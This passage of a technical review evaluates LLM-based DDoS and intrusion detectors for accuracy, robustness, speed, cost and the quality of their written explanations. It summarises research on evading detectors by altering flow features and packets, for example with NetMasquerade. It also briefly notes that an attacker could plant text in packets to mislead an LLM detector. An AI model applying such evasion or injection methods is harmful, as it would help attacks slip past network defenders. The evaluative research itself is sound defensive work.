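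The researchers fine-tuned BERT and compared it with the best of more than 50 combinations of conventional methods and settings. They first split the events at random between training and testing, then trained only on events up to a certain date and tested on later ones. In some tests, the models also received the firewall's own name for the event. The table gives the average share of events labelled correctly in each class. The last column shows the result of copying the label of the most similar stored event.

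| Training data | BERT, with event name | Best conventional, with event name | BERT, no event name | Most similar event, no event name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.2% | 81.8% |
| Up to 15 August | 79.1% | 74.4% | 72.8% | 62.3% |
| Up to 21 August | 98.2% | 93.9% | 91.7% | 81.9% |

BERT's score fell from 98% to 79% when its training data ended on 15 August, but adding six more days of data brought it back to 98%. Bui and colleagues attribute the fall to new kinds of attack. That is probably only part of the explanation. Most of the events they classed as false alarms occurred in the four days from 15 August, so BERT may also have misclassified unfamiliar false alarms.

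The recovery is also partly due to an easier test, since the later test leaves out the six difficult days, which contained 29% of the events in the earlier one. The results still suggest that frequent retraining could help a great deal if somebody can label the new events within days, but it would not help against a new kind of flood that ends in ten minutes.

BERT beat the conventional methods in every comparison based on dates, the opposite of Atif and Ali's result on a second network. The type of input may explain the difference. Packet contents often include readable text, such as web requests, which gives a model pre-trained on text an advantage, whereas flow records contain only numbers. Bui and colleagues also left out events without packet contents, so their data would not include an ordinary SYN flood. Because the firewall had already flagged every event, the study doesn't show how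 often BERT would raise an alarm on ordinary traffic.

The last column of the table shows that the closest stored event had the right label far less often when the store contained nothing from after 15 August. Detectors that depend on retrieving labelled examples, such as the carpet-bombing detector described earlier with its 80,000 stored records, might have the same problem with a new kind of flood.

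Zaro's *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detection of new attacks more directly, by leaving one attack family at a time out of the training data, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Each detector had a false positive rate of about 1%. All the detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had trained on. When a family was left out of training, a random forest caught an average of 76% of its attacks, XGBoost caught 40%, and a small transformer with no pre-training on text caught 23%.

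DDoS was only one of the six families, so these averages may not apply to floods. DoLLM did much better on unfamiliar attack vectors, but it had trained on other floods. A new reflection attack may look much like an old one, whereas password guessing looks nothing like a reflection attack.

Zaro also trained three of the detectors on the earlier part of the recordings, which cover only five days, and tested them on the later part. They still caught at least 96% of known attacks, but their false positive rates rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. On a network with a million benign flows a minute, that increase would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms every minute.

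### Moving attack flows towards the benign average

An attacker can also change a flood on purpose to avoid detection. Atif and Ali simulated this by altering the features of attack flows from UNSW with the formula

x′ = (1 − e)x + e·m

where x is the original value, m is the average for benign flows in the training data, and e is the strength of the disguise, from 0 to 1.

If an attack flow has 400 packets and the average benign flow has 50, the altered flow has 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 50 = 330 packets at e = 0.2 and 225 at e = 0.5. An attack flow of two packets would instead grow to 26 packets at e = 0.5.

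Atif and Ali changed 23 of the 29 features this way. They rounded packet and byte counts to whole numbers and did not change features such as the protocol. The test set combined 15,000 altered attack flows with 15,000 unaltered benign ones. In the table, the shares of attacks caught are calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates.

| Strength e | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 | XGBoost, attacks caught | RoBERTa, attacks caught |
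|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 | 45.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 | 69.9% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 63.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 | 49.0% | 86.7% |

RoBERTa was now clearly better, and it did not achieve this by flagging every flow as an attack. Its false positive rate was 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for XGBoost. Both rates stayed constant because the benign flows never changed.

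XGBoost's score fell, partly recovered and fell again. This fits how decision trees work: a small change can push a value past a threshold and flip the prediction, and a further change can push it past another threshold that flips the prediction back. Atif and Ali did not test whether RoBERTa was stable because its input included feature names.

At e = 1, every attack flow has the benign average value for each feature that can change. The 15,000 flows become copies of one example, which XGBoost labelled benign and RoBERTa labelled an attack. Atif and Ali rightly draw no conclusions from this result, because it rests on a single example.

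RoBERTa's result raises a question about the rest of the table, because an average flow can be unlike any real one. If most benign flows have three packets and a few have 10,000, hardly any will have the average number. RoBERTa may therefore have flagged some altered flows for their odd mixture of values rather than for remaining signs of the attack. An attacker who imitated real benign flows would avoid such mixtures. Atif and Ali acknowledge that imitating a nearby benign flow would probably be a harder test.

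These results also come from a single training run of RoBERTa. Atif and Ali did not turn the altered features back into packets, so some of the changes may be impossible for a real attacker. Impossible changes would make the models look weaker than they are, while the simple choice of target makes them look stronger. The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness, although Atif and Ali call them an upper bound because some changes may be impossible.

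### Other tests with altered features

Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, tested seven LLMs with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, some of them fine-tuned. Li changed only features that the sender controls, such as the number of packets sent. Li chose the changes by testing them on a separate XGBoost model, then gave the same altered flows to the LLMs and to LightGBM, which, like XGBoost, uses decision trees. The table shows how often the changes turned a correct label into a wrong one.

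| Data set | LLMs, average | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 29% | 32% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29% | 33% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69% | 48% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54% | 8% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 31% | 44% |

On UNSW-NB15, where RoBERTa had looked much less vulnerable than XGBoost, the two kinds of model were about equally vulnerable. On RT-IoT2022 the LLMs were seven times as vulnerable as LightGBM, while on HIKARI-2021 they were less vulnerable. A result from one data set is therefore not enough to support Atif and Ali's general advice to prefer RoBERTa when attackers are likely to adapt.

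Li's results also depend on how Li chose the changes. When Li altered one feature at a time, the LLMs changed their answers on RT-IoT2022 only 0.5% of the time.

Some of these errors would not help a DDoS attacker. The percentages include benign flows that the models mislabelled and, apparently, attacks that they labelled as the wrong type of attack, which would still raise an alarm. For attack flows alone, the LLMs' error rate ranged from 39% on NSL-KDD to 78% on CIC-IDS-2018. Li did not check whether the altered flows would still work as attacks.

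In Zaro's tests, two models built from decision trees, XGBoost and the random forest, still caught more than 99% of known attacks after changes chosen specifically to fool them. XGBoost's figure was only 45% in Atif and Ali's test, probably because they let the features change more. In Zaro's main tests, a typical feature could at most roughly double, and the server's replies had to stay the same. Atif and Ali's formula can turn a flow of two packets into one of 26. Their UNSW attacks are also quieter than the floods that make up most of Zaro's attack data, so those attacks may have needed less disguise.

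Random noise is a weaker test than any of these. It may resemble measurement errors, but an attacker would choose changes that help the attack get through. *BERTector* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.94 for its language model and 0.82 for XGBoost after one kind of noise was added to the features of NSL-KDD.

### Altered packets

Changing a table of features is much easier than changing traffic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for realistic attacks. The attacker must have a way to make the change, and the altered traffic must still serve its purpose, survive the detector's preprocessing and look plausible. Features are also linked, so a bot that sends fewer packets in the same time also lowers its packet rate and probably its total bytes, whether or not those changes help disguise it.

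In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) tested disguised attacks against a detector that learns to reconstruct normal traffic and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of attack. They altered the gaps between packets in recordings of scans and spoofing attacks, which fooled the detector while the altered data stayed in the computer's memory. After they saved the data as a packet file and loaded it again, the detector's scores returned to nearly their original values. Saving undid much of the change because the file format rounds times to whole microseconds and the timestamps have to increase.

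Other evasion methods still work when the traffic is sent as real packets. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes NetMasquerade, which learns normal patterns of packet sizes and delays and uses them to alter attack traffic. The only information it needs about the detector is whether earlier test traffic got through. The researchers sent the altered packets through a network card and tested six detectors on 12 kinds of attack. On average, about 97% of malicious flows went undetected.

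The attacks included SYN floods and floods that use SSDP, a device-discovery protocol that attackers exploit for reflection. Kitsune, a detector based on autoencoders, missed 93% of the SYN flood flows and 82% of the SSDP flows. NetBeacon, which runs decision trees inside network switches, missed over 99.9% of both.

None of the six detectors was an LLM. Atif and Ali and Li tested language models, but only on altered feature values, so there appears to be no published test of an LLM detector on attack packets that someone actually altered and sent. NetMasquerade's results don't show how an LLM detector would perform, since it might be more or less sensitive to the same changes. If an LLM receives packet contents, an attacker can also plant text in the packets to mislead it, a weakness the six detectors don't have.

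The closest evidence on transformers comes from traffic encoders. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) tested ET-BERT and three similar models on input with altered bytes. The models' accuracy fell more when the changes affected the most important bytes. Training on altered samples prevented much of the loss and kept the Macro-F1 of all four above 0.84. But the training used the same kinds of change as the test, and an attacker could choose others. The survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) concludes that such training helps only to a limited extent.

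### What disguise costs a flood

An attacker who steals data slowly may still succeed, but a DDoS flood has to send enough traffic to overwhelm its target. In the example above, reducing each flow from 400 packets to 225 removes 44% of the packets, so the attacker would need about 1.8 times as many flows to send the same number.

Making packets larger can also weaken an attack. *NetGuise* (2026) studies disguises that only add padding or delay to packets. Delays lower the rate of a flood. Padding doesn't weaken an attack that tries to fill a link, but it does weaken a SYN flood, which relies on the number of packets. A bot with an upload speed of 10 megabits per second can send about 20,800 60-byte packets per second, but only about 2,080 600-byte packets.

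Disguising a flood may weaken it only slightly in practice. Liu, Zhao and colleagues designed NetMasquerade to preserve the sending rate, and it never needed more than ten modification steps. They compared each flood's bandwidth before and after modification using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.009 for the SSDP flood and 0.013 for the SYN flood, so both kept almost all their bandwidth. The researchers did not test whether the altered traffic would have made a server fail.

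The SSDP result may also be too favourable to the attacker. Liu, Zhao and colleagues altered recorded flood traffic directly, but in a real reflection attack, the attacker can control the size and timing of the packets reaching the victim only indirectly, through the requests that trigger them.

A flood meant to fill a 10-gigabit link has to send about 10 gigabits per second towards it, so the router's interface counters will show the rise even if each flow looks normal. Disguising the traffic causes more trouble when the operator then has to decide which flows to drop or divert for scrubbing. Application-layer floods need little bandwidth, so they may not show up in the counters.

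## Measurements of speed and cost

A correct label is of little use if it arrives after the attack has ended. Throughput is the number of flows a system can process per second. Latency is the time between giving the system an item and getting its label. Time to mitigation runs from the first attack packet until the network starts to drop or divert the flood.

A system can have high throughput and still be slow to label each flow. A program that labels a batch of 20 million flows in 20 seconds has a throughput of a million flows a second, but each label takes 20 seconds to arrive. An LLM that answers in 0.2 seconds has low latency, but it labels only five flows a second if it handles one request at a time. Detection can also be a minute late, even with an instant detector, if the router reports its flows once a minute.

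### Where the time goes

Time to mitigation is the sum of four delays:

T = T(export) + T(queue) + T(inference) + T(diversion)

Li and colleagues planned one-minute flow reports for DoLLM, so the next report would come up to 60 seconds after an attack starts, and 30 seconds after on average. They also planned to sample one packet in 4,000. On a link carrying 10 million packets a second, the router would therefore record 2,500 packets a second, and a one-minute report would contain at most 150,000 flows.

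DoLLM ran on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU (the type of chip that usually runs LLMs). A transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and DoLLM treats each flow as one token, so its seven-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations per flow. If the GPU sustains 80 trillion operations a second, about half its rated speed, DoLLM would label roughly 5,700 flows a second and finish the report in about 26 seconds. The table below also assumes that the new BGP route takes effect after 30 seconds.

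| Average delay | DoLLM | XGBoost | DoLLM, reports every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the report | 30 s | 30 s | 5 s |
| Queue | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Inference | 26 s | 0.1 s | 4 s |
| Diversion | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 86 s | 60 s | 39 s |

In this example, sending reports more often would save more time than replacing the LLM with XGBoost. But each report would then contain fewer sampled packets, which might make the attack harder to recognise.

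A backlog forms when the model can't finish one report before the next arrives. In one test, a fine-tuned GPT-2 processed 229 flows a second. At that speed, a report of 150,000 flows would take about 11 minutes. If a report that size arrived every minute, the backlog would grow by about ten minutes of work each minute.

The retrieval-based detector in *Intelligent Detection and Mitigation of Carpet-Bombing DDoS Attacks in SDN* avoids most of these delays. After each ten-second reading of a switch port, Gemma 4 takes about 2.1 seconds per request on a server with an A100 data-centre GPU, and the controller blocks the attacking port directly. If the first reading contains enough attack traffic, the controller could block the port about 12 seconds after the attack begins.

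That figure assumes there is no queue. Checking the ports of the test network's thirty hosts one at a time would take 63 seconds. To finish within ten seconds, the server would have to process at least seven requests at once without slowing down. A large provider has far more ports than the test network.

The other models took between 0.92 and 4.77 seconds per request. Some of them, such as Grok and Gemini, run on their developers' servers, so a DDoS attack that fills the operator's internet link could also cut off access to the model, unless the operator has a separate connection.

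### Measured speeds

The table shows published speeds for single items or batches. The rates for Mistral and Gemma are one divided by the time per request, so they apply only when requests are processed one at a time.

| Method | Study | Hardware | Items per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Mehavilla and colleagues | Xeon Silver 4210 server processor | 1,581,027 |
| Random forest | Mehavilla and colleagues | Same processor | 99,255 |
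| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Mehavilla and colleagues | RTX 2060 GPU | 229 |
| GPT-Neo, fine-tuned | Mehavilla and colleagues | RTX 2060 GPU | 158 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | Mehavilla and colleagues | RTX 2060 GPU | 105 |
| XGBoost | *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* | Not given | About 1,000,000 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* | Not given | About 100 |
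| XGBoost | Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani | Laptop processor | About 1,900,000 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani | Same laptop processor | 0.1 (9.99 s each) |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani | Remote GPU, through an API | 5.9 (0.17 s each) |
| Gemma 4 31B, with retrieval | *Intelligent Detection and Mitigation of Carpet-Bombing DDoS Attacks in SDN* | A100 server | 0.5 (2.10 s each) |

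Three studies found that XGBoost can label at least a million flows a second. The exact speed ratios between XGBoost and the language models are less reliable. Atif and Ali report that XGBoost was 5,806 times as fast as RoBERTa, but RoBERTa's time included converting each flow to text and then tokens, while XGBoost received numbers that were ready to use. The fastest rates in Mehavilla and colleagues' tests also come from very short runs. XGBoost's rate is equivalent to labelling 40,000 test flows in 25 milliseconds.

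Mehavilla and colleagues describe LLMs as 10,000 times slower than conventional methods. This is true of GPT-Neo compared with XGBoost when the task is to separate attacks from benign traffic. With four classes, XGBoost slowed to 456,621 flows a second, about 1,850 times GPT-2's rate. The random forest in the table was only about 430 times as fast as GPT-2.

GPT-2 ran more than twice as fast, at 517 flows a second, when the researchers trained it from random weights instead of using the pre-trained version. (They give this figure for GPT-2 in their table but for GPT-Neo in their text.) They attribute the difference to pre-training, but pre-training changes the values of a model's weights, not the number of calculations. The difference more likely comes from the pre-trained version's LoRA adapter, which adds calculations to many layers, or from the time needed to unpack compressed weights.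 An operator can avoid the adapter's extra calculations by adding LoRA's correction to the original weights before deployment.

GPT-2 used only 12–33% of the GPU during the test, so larger batches might have increased its throughput. Llama used 94–96%, which left little room to increase its throughput on that card.

### How many copies a busy link needs

The number of model copies needed is the rate at which flows arrive divided by the throughput of one copy. The table applies this to a million flows a second, a million flows a minute, and the 2,500 sampled flows a second from the DoLLM example. For Mistral, the table gives the number of requests in progress at any moment.

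| Model | 1,000,000 a second | 1,000,000 a minute | 2,500 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, server processor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-2, RTX 2060 | 4,367 | 73 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RTX 2060 | 9,524 | 159 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B, API | 170,000 | 2,834 | 425 |

The RTX 2060 is an old consumer card with 6 gigabytes of memory, and a current data-centre GPU could considerably reduce the number of copies of GPT-2 and Llama needed. Even if GPT-2 ran twenty times faster, processing a million flows a second would still take 219 copies, while one server processor can do the same work with XGBoost.

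Sampling greatly reduces the computation needed. A national internet provider could afford two dozen small GPUs, so throughput is a weak argument against using an LLM on heavily sampled records. However, sampling misses some small flows.

### Energy and money

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used processor time, totalled across all cores, as a rough measure of energy use. Mistral used 20,860 seconds of processor time for 300 records, or about 70 seconds per record. XGBoost used 1.68 seconds for about 243,000 records, or about 7 millionths of a second per record. That is about a ten-millionth of Mistral's time per record.

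Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's published totals for Mistral are twice as high, but they seem to include the same work twice. The total for zero-shot prompting is 41,720.5 seconds, which is double the inference time plus 0.8 seconds, and the few-shot total shows the same pattern. Running a seven-billion-parameter model on a laptop processor is also unusually inefficient. The API was about 60 times faster, but the researchers could not measure the remote server's energy use.

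Token counts give a rough idea of API costs. The zero-shot requests averaged 55 tokens and the few-shot requests 170. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, zero-shot labelling of a million flows would cost $5.50. This would come to about $7,900 a day for a network with a million flows a minute, and about $475,000 a day for one with a million flows a second. The few-shot prompt would roughly triple these costs.

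For comparison, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) estimated the computing cost of conventional detectors at under $0.0003 per million events. Those events were simulated log entries from a large company rather than network flows, so the comparison shows only the rough size of the difference in cost.

### Making each label cheaper

DoLLM saves computation by labelling 64 flows in one pass. It saves more by using one token per flow, while a prompt that describes a flow in words may need 50 or more. It also saves computation by not generating written answers. But DoLLM has to wait for a batch of flows and cannot explain its labels in words.

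Using only 16 of Llama's 32 layers would further reduce computation, by roughly half. This hardly changed DoLLM's accuracy on simulated carpet bombing, but the removed layers might matter more for traffic that is harder to classify.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at four, so it can fit on a much cheaper GPU. Rounding the weights can make the labels less accurate. Quantisation also doesn't always make the model faster, because some software converts the weights back to 16 bits before each calculation. In *Minimalist LLMs for Network Attack Detection Via Quantization and Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025), Ur Rehman, Rustam and colleagues combined quantisation with LoRA for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, arguing that full-size LLMs need too much computation for real-time security work.

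Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small model runs faster, but it inherits some of the large model's mistakes and usually loses the ability to handle other tasks. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) recommends a small distilled model for immediate filtering and a larger LLM for detailed investigation.

It is unclear what the small model would gain from a large model as its teacher on flow records. A teacher is useful only if its labels are better than those the small model could learn from directly, and XGBoost already matches or beats LLMs in most benchmark tests. For packet contents, Atif and Ali note that Bui and colleagues found no measurable benefit from replacing BERT with the much larger Mistral-7B.

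### Calling the LLM only after an alarm

The largest saving comes from having a lightweight detector examine all traffic and send only suspicious items to the LLM. Li and colleagues suggest a simple version in which a traffic threshold activates DoLLM during a flood. For carpet bombing, the threshold would have to apply to the total traffic on the link.

Canale timed the stages of such a system. Matching an event against known attack patterns took about a millionth of a second, and combining weak signals into an alert took 4 to 11 millionths. The LLM took 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert, but it delayed only the alert it was processing.

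The first detector still has to be selective. With a million benign flows a minute, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms a minute. An LLM that takes two seconds per alarm would need 34 copies to keep up with the false alarms alone. A carpet-bombing attack could also trigger a separate alarm for each of 100 addresses, which one LLM would take 200 seconds to process. Grouping related alarms into a single incident would avoid most of that delay.

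The LLM never sees an attack that the first detector misses. If it can also dismiss alarms, it may discard some of the attacks that the first detector caught. The share of attacks that the whole system reports is

R = R₁ × R₂

where R₁ is the share caught by the first detector and R₂ is the share of those that the LLM keeps. In Canale's simulation, the LLM removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also 31–44% of the attacks. A first detector that caught 95% of attacks would then be part of a system that reported only 53–66% of them.

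Canale reduced this loss by restricting which alerts the LLM could close. The most serious alerts went directly to human analysts, and the LLM could close others only when its stated confidence was at least 0.9. In the first three simulated networks, the LLM (Gemini 4) dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulated networks, it dismissed four attacks.

These attacks involved things like stolen credentials and data theft, so the error rates can't be applied to DDoS floods. The multiplication still applies to any system in which the LLM can cancel an alarm. An LLM that only adds an explanation cannot reduce the number of attacks caught.

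A detector that needs little computation can also clear benign traffic and leave the rest for closer analysis. *immUNITY* (2026) does this for slow, low-volume attacks, using decision trees on a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processors. The card can classify a flow once its third packet arrives. It cleared 98% of benign flows, but 7% of the flows it cleared were attacks, which would not reach a later detector. That 7% depends on how common attacks were in the test.

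Flows with only one or two packets, such as those in a SYN flood with forged addresses, go to rules that compare several flows.

*Think Fast* (2025) added an LLM to several conventional detectors on a gateway for household and industrial devices. Energy use was at most 100 joules, and latency rose by less than 35% and stayed within 1.5 seconds. The LLM therefore added no more than about 0.4 seconds. The latency figures also suggest that some of the original systems took around a second, far longer than a decision tree needs to classify a flow. The percentage increase may be small partly because other steps in the process were already slow.

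### Running models inside the network

Network cards and switches can analyse traffic without first sending it to a server, but they have limited memory and support fewer kinds of calculation. *FENIX* (2025) notes that neural networks often become less accurate when they are made to fit into switches. Its design connects a switch to an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, which runs the neural network.

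*Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* reports that traffic encoders such as ET-BERT can take seconds to process traffic on a SmartNIC. The paper's own pre-trained model, Nepco, takes milliseconds on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card, up to 328 times faster than existing encoders on the same hardware. Nepco replaces self-attention with convolution, which detects patterns in short stretches of bytes, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. It also replaces the usual tokenisation with table lookups.

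Nepco classifies a flow from its first five packets, whereas some models designed for switches need up to 2,048. This is an advantage for long flows, because waiting for packets can take longer than the calculation itself, but it helps less with a flood of one-packet flows. Millisecond latency also does not guarantee enough throughput for a busy link. A card that spent one millisecond on each flow and handled flows one at a time would process only 1,000 a second.

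Nepco shows that a model pre-trained on traffic can run on fast hardware. But Nepco is neither a transformer nor an LLM, so the result is little evidence of whether an LLM could run on the same card.

### What "real time" has meant in practice

The best-supported claim about LLMs working in "real time" is that they can assess one alert within seconds. Several models have done this, though Canale's tests show that a model can answer quickly and still dismiss a real attack. Tests of the retrieval-based detector also support a stronger claim, that it can block an attack automatically soon after it starts, but only on a small emulated network.

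None of the measured LLMs is nearly fast enough to label every flow on a link carrying a million flows a second. Based on the estimate above, a model like DoLLM could probably label sampled flow records within a minute, but Li and colleagues did not time their full deployment plan. A convincing test would measure the delay between the first attack packet and the first packet the scrubber drops, while the network carries its normal traffic.

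## Tests of written explanations and incident investigations

Besides labelling traffic, an LLM can explain an alert from another detector, name the type of attack, or recommend a response. These tasks need separate tests, because a model can correctly name a DNS amplification attack and then recommend a firewall rule that cuts off the victim's own DNS. The published tests are small, and most don't include false alarms, where a persuasive explanation could do the most harm.

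### Explaining another detector's alert

In *eX-NIDS*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B explained 50 malicious flows from a NetFlow version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They told the models that a detector had flagged each flow and asked why. One prompt contained only the flow record, and the other added field definitions, protocol names, the location and reputation of the IP addresses, and earlier connections.

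Two experts checked every explanation by hand. They counted an explanation as correct only if all its arguments were valid, as feature-consistent if it used the record's values and units properly, and as factually consistent if it contained no invented or miscalculated details.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Feature-consistent | Factually consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, flow only | 26% | 84% | 42% |
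| Llama 3, added context | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4, flow only | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, added context | 80% | 100% | 92% |

The added context cut Llama 3's invented details by 48 percentage points (the paper's text gives 38), but almost two-thirds of its explanations still contained a bad argument. GPT-4 made fewer errors of both kinds with the context. Because the test covered only 50 flows, GPT-4's true rate of correct explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The experts scored each measure separately, so an explanation with an invented detail could still count as correct. The share of GPT-4's explanations with no fault of any kind was therefore somewhere between 72% and 80%.

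One published example shows how difficult this scoring is. The flow is a small web connection of 21 packets and about 3,650 bytes, with a recorded duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds. GPT-4's explanation, written with the added context, describes a connection of over 71 minutes that might be maintaining unauthorised access. GPT-4 converted the duration to minutes correctly, but the recorded duration is almost certainly an error. A 32-bit microsecond counter resets after 4,294,967 milliseconds, 47 more than the recorded value, and the same record gives a duration of 47 milliseconds in each direction. The recorded throughput also fits 47 milliseconds rather than 71 minutes.

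The same explanation describes SYN, ACK and FIN flags in one flow as unusual. They normally appear together, because a flow record combines the flags of all its packets and an ordinary TCP connection opens with a SYN and closes with a FIN. Houssel and colleagues present this explanation as better than the one written without context, and it does usefully add that the source address had a history of password guessing. They don't say whether the experts counted it as correct.

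The prompt also limits what an operator can learn from such explanations, because it includes the detector's verdict that the flow is malicious but not how the detector reached it. The LLM therefore gives reasons why a flow like this might be malicious, which may not be why the detector flagged it. SHAP, an older method, produces results that are harder to read but describe the classifier itself, because it calculates how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output.

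All 50 flows were malicious, so the test does not show how the models would explain a false alarm. When GPT-4 explained the web connection without added context, it gave eight reasons for suspicion, including the use of port 80, the standard port for web traffic. A model that finds reasons this easily could make a false alarm look convincing.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) has the same gap. It used an LLM to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the true description of an attack supported each explanation. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations to check the LLM's scores. Average scores from the LLM ranged from 3.79 for classifying activity to 4.64 for lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another. But the ratings covered only activity that the models had correctly flagged.

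Bui and colleagues suggest having a small fine-tuned model label an event and a general-purpose LLM write the report. They found that retrieving similar past attacks improved the explanations, but they judged this from examples and did not score the explanations.

### How Holmes investigates an attack

*IDS-Agent*, from 2024, was an early LLM agent for this work. Its LLM chooses a sequence of actions, such as preparing the data, running classifiers and looking up documents or past cases, then combines the results. It reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.75 on two data sets from networks of smart devices, and detected 61% of attacks of unfamiliar types. These figures measure the final labels, which depend partly on the classifiers it calls, and do not show whether its explanations were right.

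Holmes, the DDoS agent that Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, makes its evidence easier to check. Once the counters and sampled packets indicate an attack, its software writes an evidence file from the packet capture. For UDP traffic, it selects a few packets of the most common lengths and records any readable text, the share of printable characters and the entropy of the bytes. For TCP traffic, it mainly counts flags. Fixed limits on packets and characters keep the file small.

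The LLM, OpenPangu, has seven billion parameters. It first decides what the packet contents look like, such as random noise or web headers. It then chooses between a reflection attack and a direct flood, and finally names the attack type. Under the prompt's rules, it may not identify a protocol by port number, because attackers can randomise ports. If the traffic is mainly TCP, it may answer only SYN flood, ACK flood, HTTP/2 Rapid Reset (an attack that repeatedly opens and cancels web requests) or unknown.

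The report must contain two to six pieces of evidence, each with an exact quotation from the file. It also includes recommended actions and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues replayed recorded reflection attacks and scripted floods in a simulated network for 15 minutes and tabulated ten of the resulting incidents. Attackers use NetBIOS, LDAP, SNMP, MSSQL and SSDP services as reflectors, as they do DNS.

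| Attack | Holmes's label | Main evidence in the file | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDP flood | UDP flood | Contents resembling noise | 0.90 |
| ACK flood | SYN flood | 97.7% of packets with only the ACK flag | 0.95 |
| SYN flood | SYN flood | 99.5% with only the SYN flag, some web text | 0.75 |
| DNS reflection | DNS reflection | A domain name | 0.90 |
| NetBIOS reflection | UDP flood | NetBIOS group names | 0.85 |
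| LDAP reflection | LDAP reflection | Directory attributes | 0.95 |
| SNMP reflection | SNMP reflection | An SNMP banner | 0.80 |
| MSSQL reflection | Generic reflection | Database server fields | 0.93 |
| SSDP reflection | Generic reflection | Device-discovery headers | 0.95 |
| MSSQL reflection | MSSQL reflection | Database server fields | 0.92 |

Six of the ten labels are right. Two of the four errors are fairly mild, because Holmes labelled the attack as reflection but did not name the protocol. Nine of the ten labels would be right if the task were only to distinguish reflection from direct flooding. The researchers chose these incidents as representative examples, so the table is not a reliable estimate of accuracy.

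Holmes named the protocol in only four of seven reflection attacks, although the files for the other three also contained strong clues to it. This contradicts the researchers' statement that Holmes consistently identifies reflection attacks when the packets contain such clues. The two MSSQL incidents had very similar evidence but received different labels, even though the researchers had set the model to avoid random variation in its answers.

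### A true quotation with a wrong conclusion

The quotation rule can make a model cite real evidence, but it can't ensure that the model's conclusion follows from that evidence. In the case of the ACK flood mislabelled as a SYN flood, the evidence file recorded that 97.7% of packets had only the ACK flag, whereas a SYN flood consists of packets with the SYN flag and no ACK flag. Quoting that figure exactly would satisfy the rule, even though the figure contradicts the label.

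The mistake could lead an operator to choose the wrong defence. SYN cookies, a common defence against SYN floods, let a server answer connection requests without storing half-open connections. They would do little against an ACK flood.

A few lines of code could label both TCP floods correctly by comparing the shares of SYN-only and ACK-only packets. Searches for typical protocol text might also identify many of the reflection attacks. Chen and colleagues don't compare Holmes with rules of this kind, so their test doesn't show how much the LLM adds beyond what the software that prepares its evidence does.

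The paper also discusses as a failure an incident that its table marks as correct, a SYN flood with web text in its packets. The text apparently distracted the model from the TCP flags. The model's written reasoning may have gone wrong before it reached the right label, or the discussion may refer to another run. The paper does not analyse the four incidents marked as wrong.

Every incident in the table is an attack, so the results also can't show how often Holmes raises false alarms. For example, a rush of legitimate visitors buying concert tickets could push the same counters over their limits, and the test does not show whether Holmes would recognise this as harmless.

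### Stated confidence

Holmes's stated confidence averaged 0.87 when its label was right and 0.92 when it was wrong. If the two generic reflection labels were counted as right, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.90, and the confidence would still not distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

The Brier score measures how well stated confidence matches the results:

B = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Holmes's ten labels give a score of 0.35, while assigning a confidence of 0.6 to every answer would give 0.24. Ten incidents are too few to establish that Holmes is more confident when it is wrong, but they suggest that an operator should not act automatically on high confidence. An operator who accepted every label with a confidence of 0.9 or above would accept seven of the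 ten, and three of those would be wrong.

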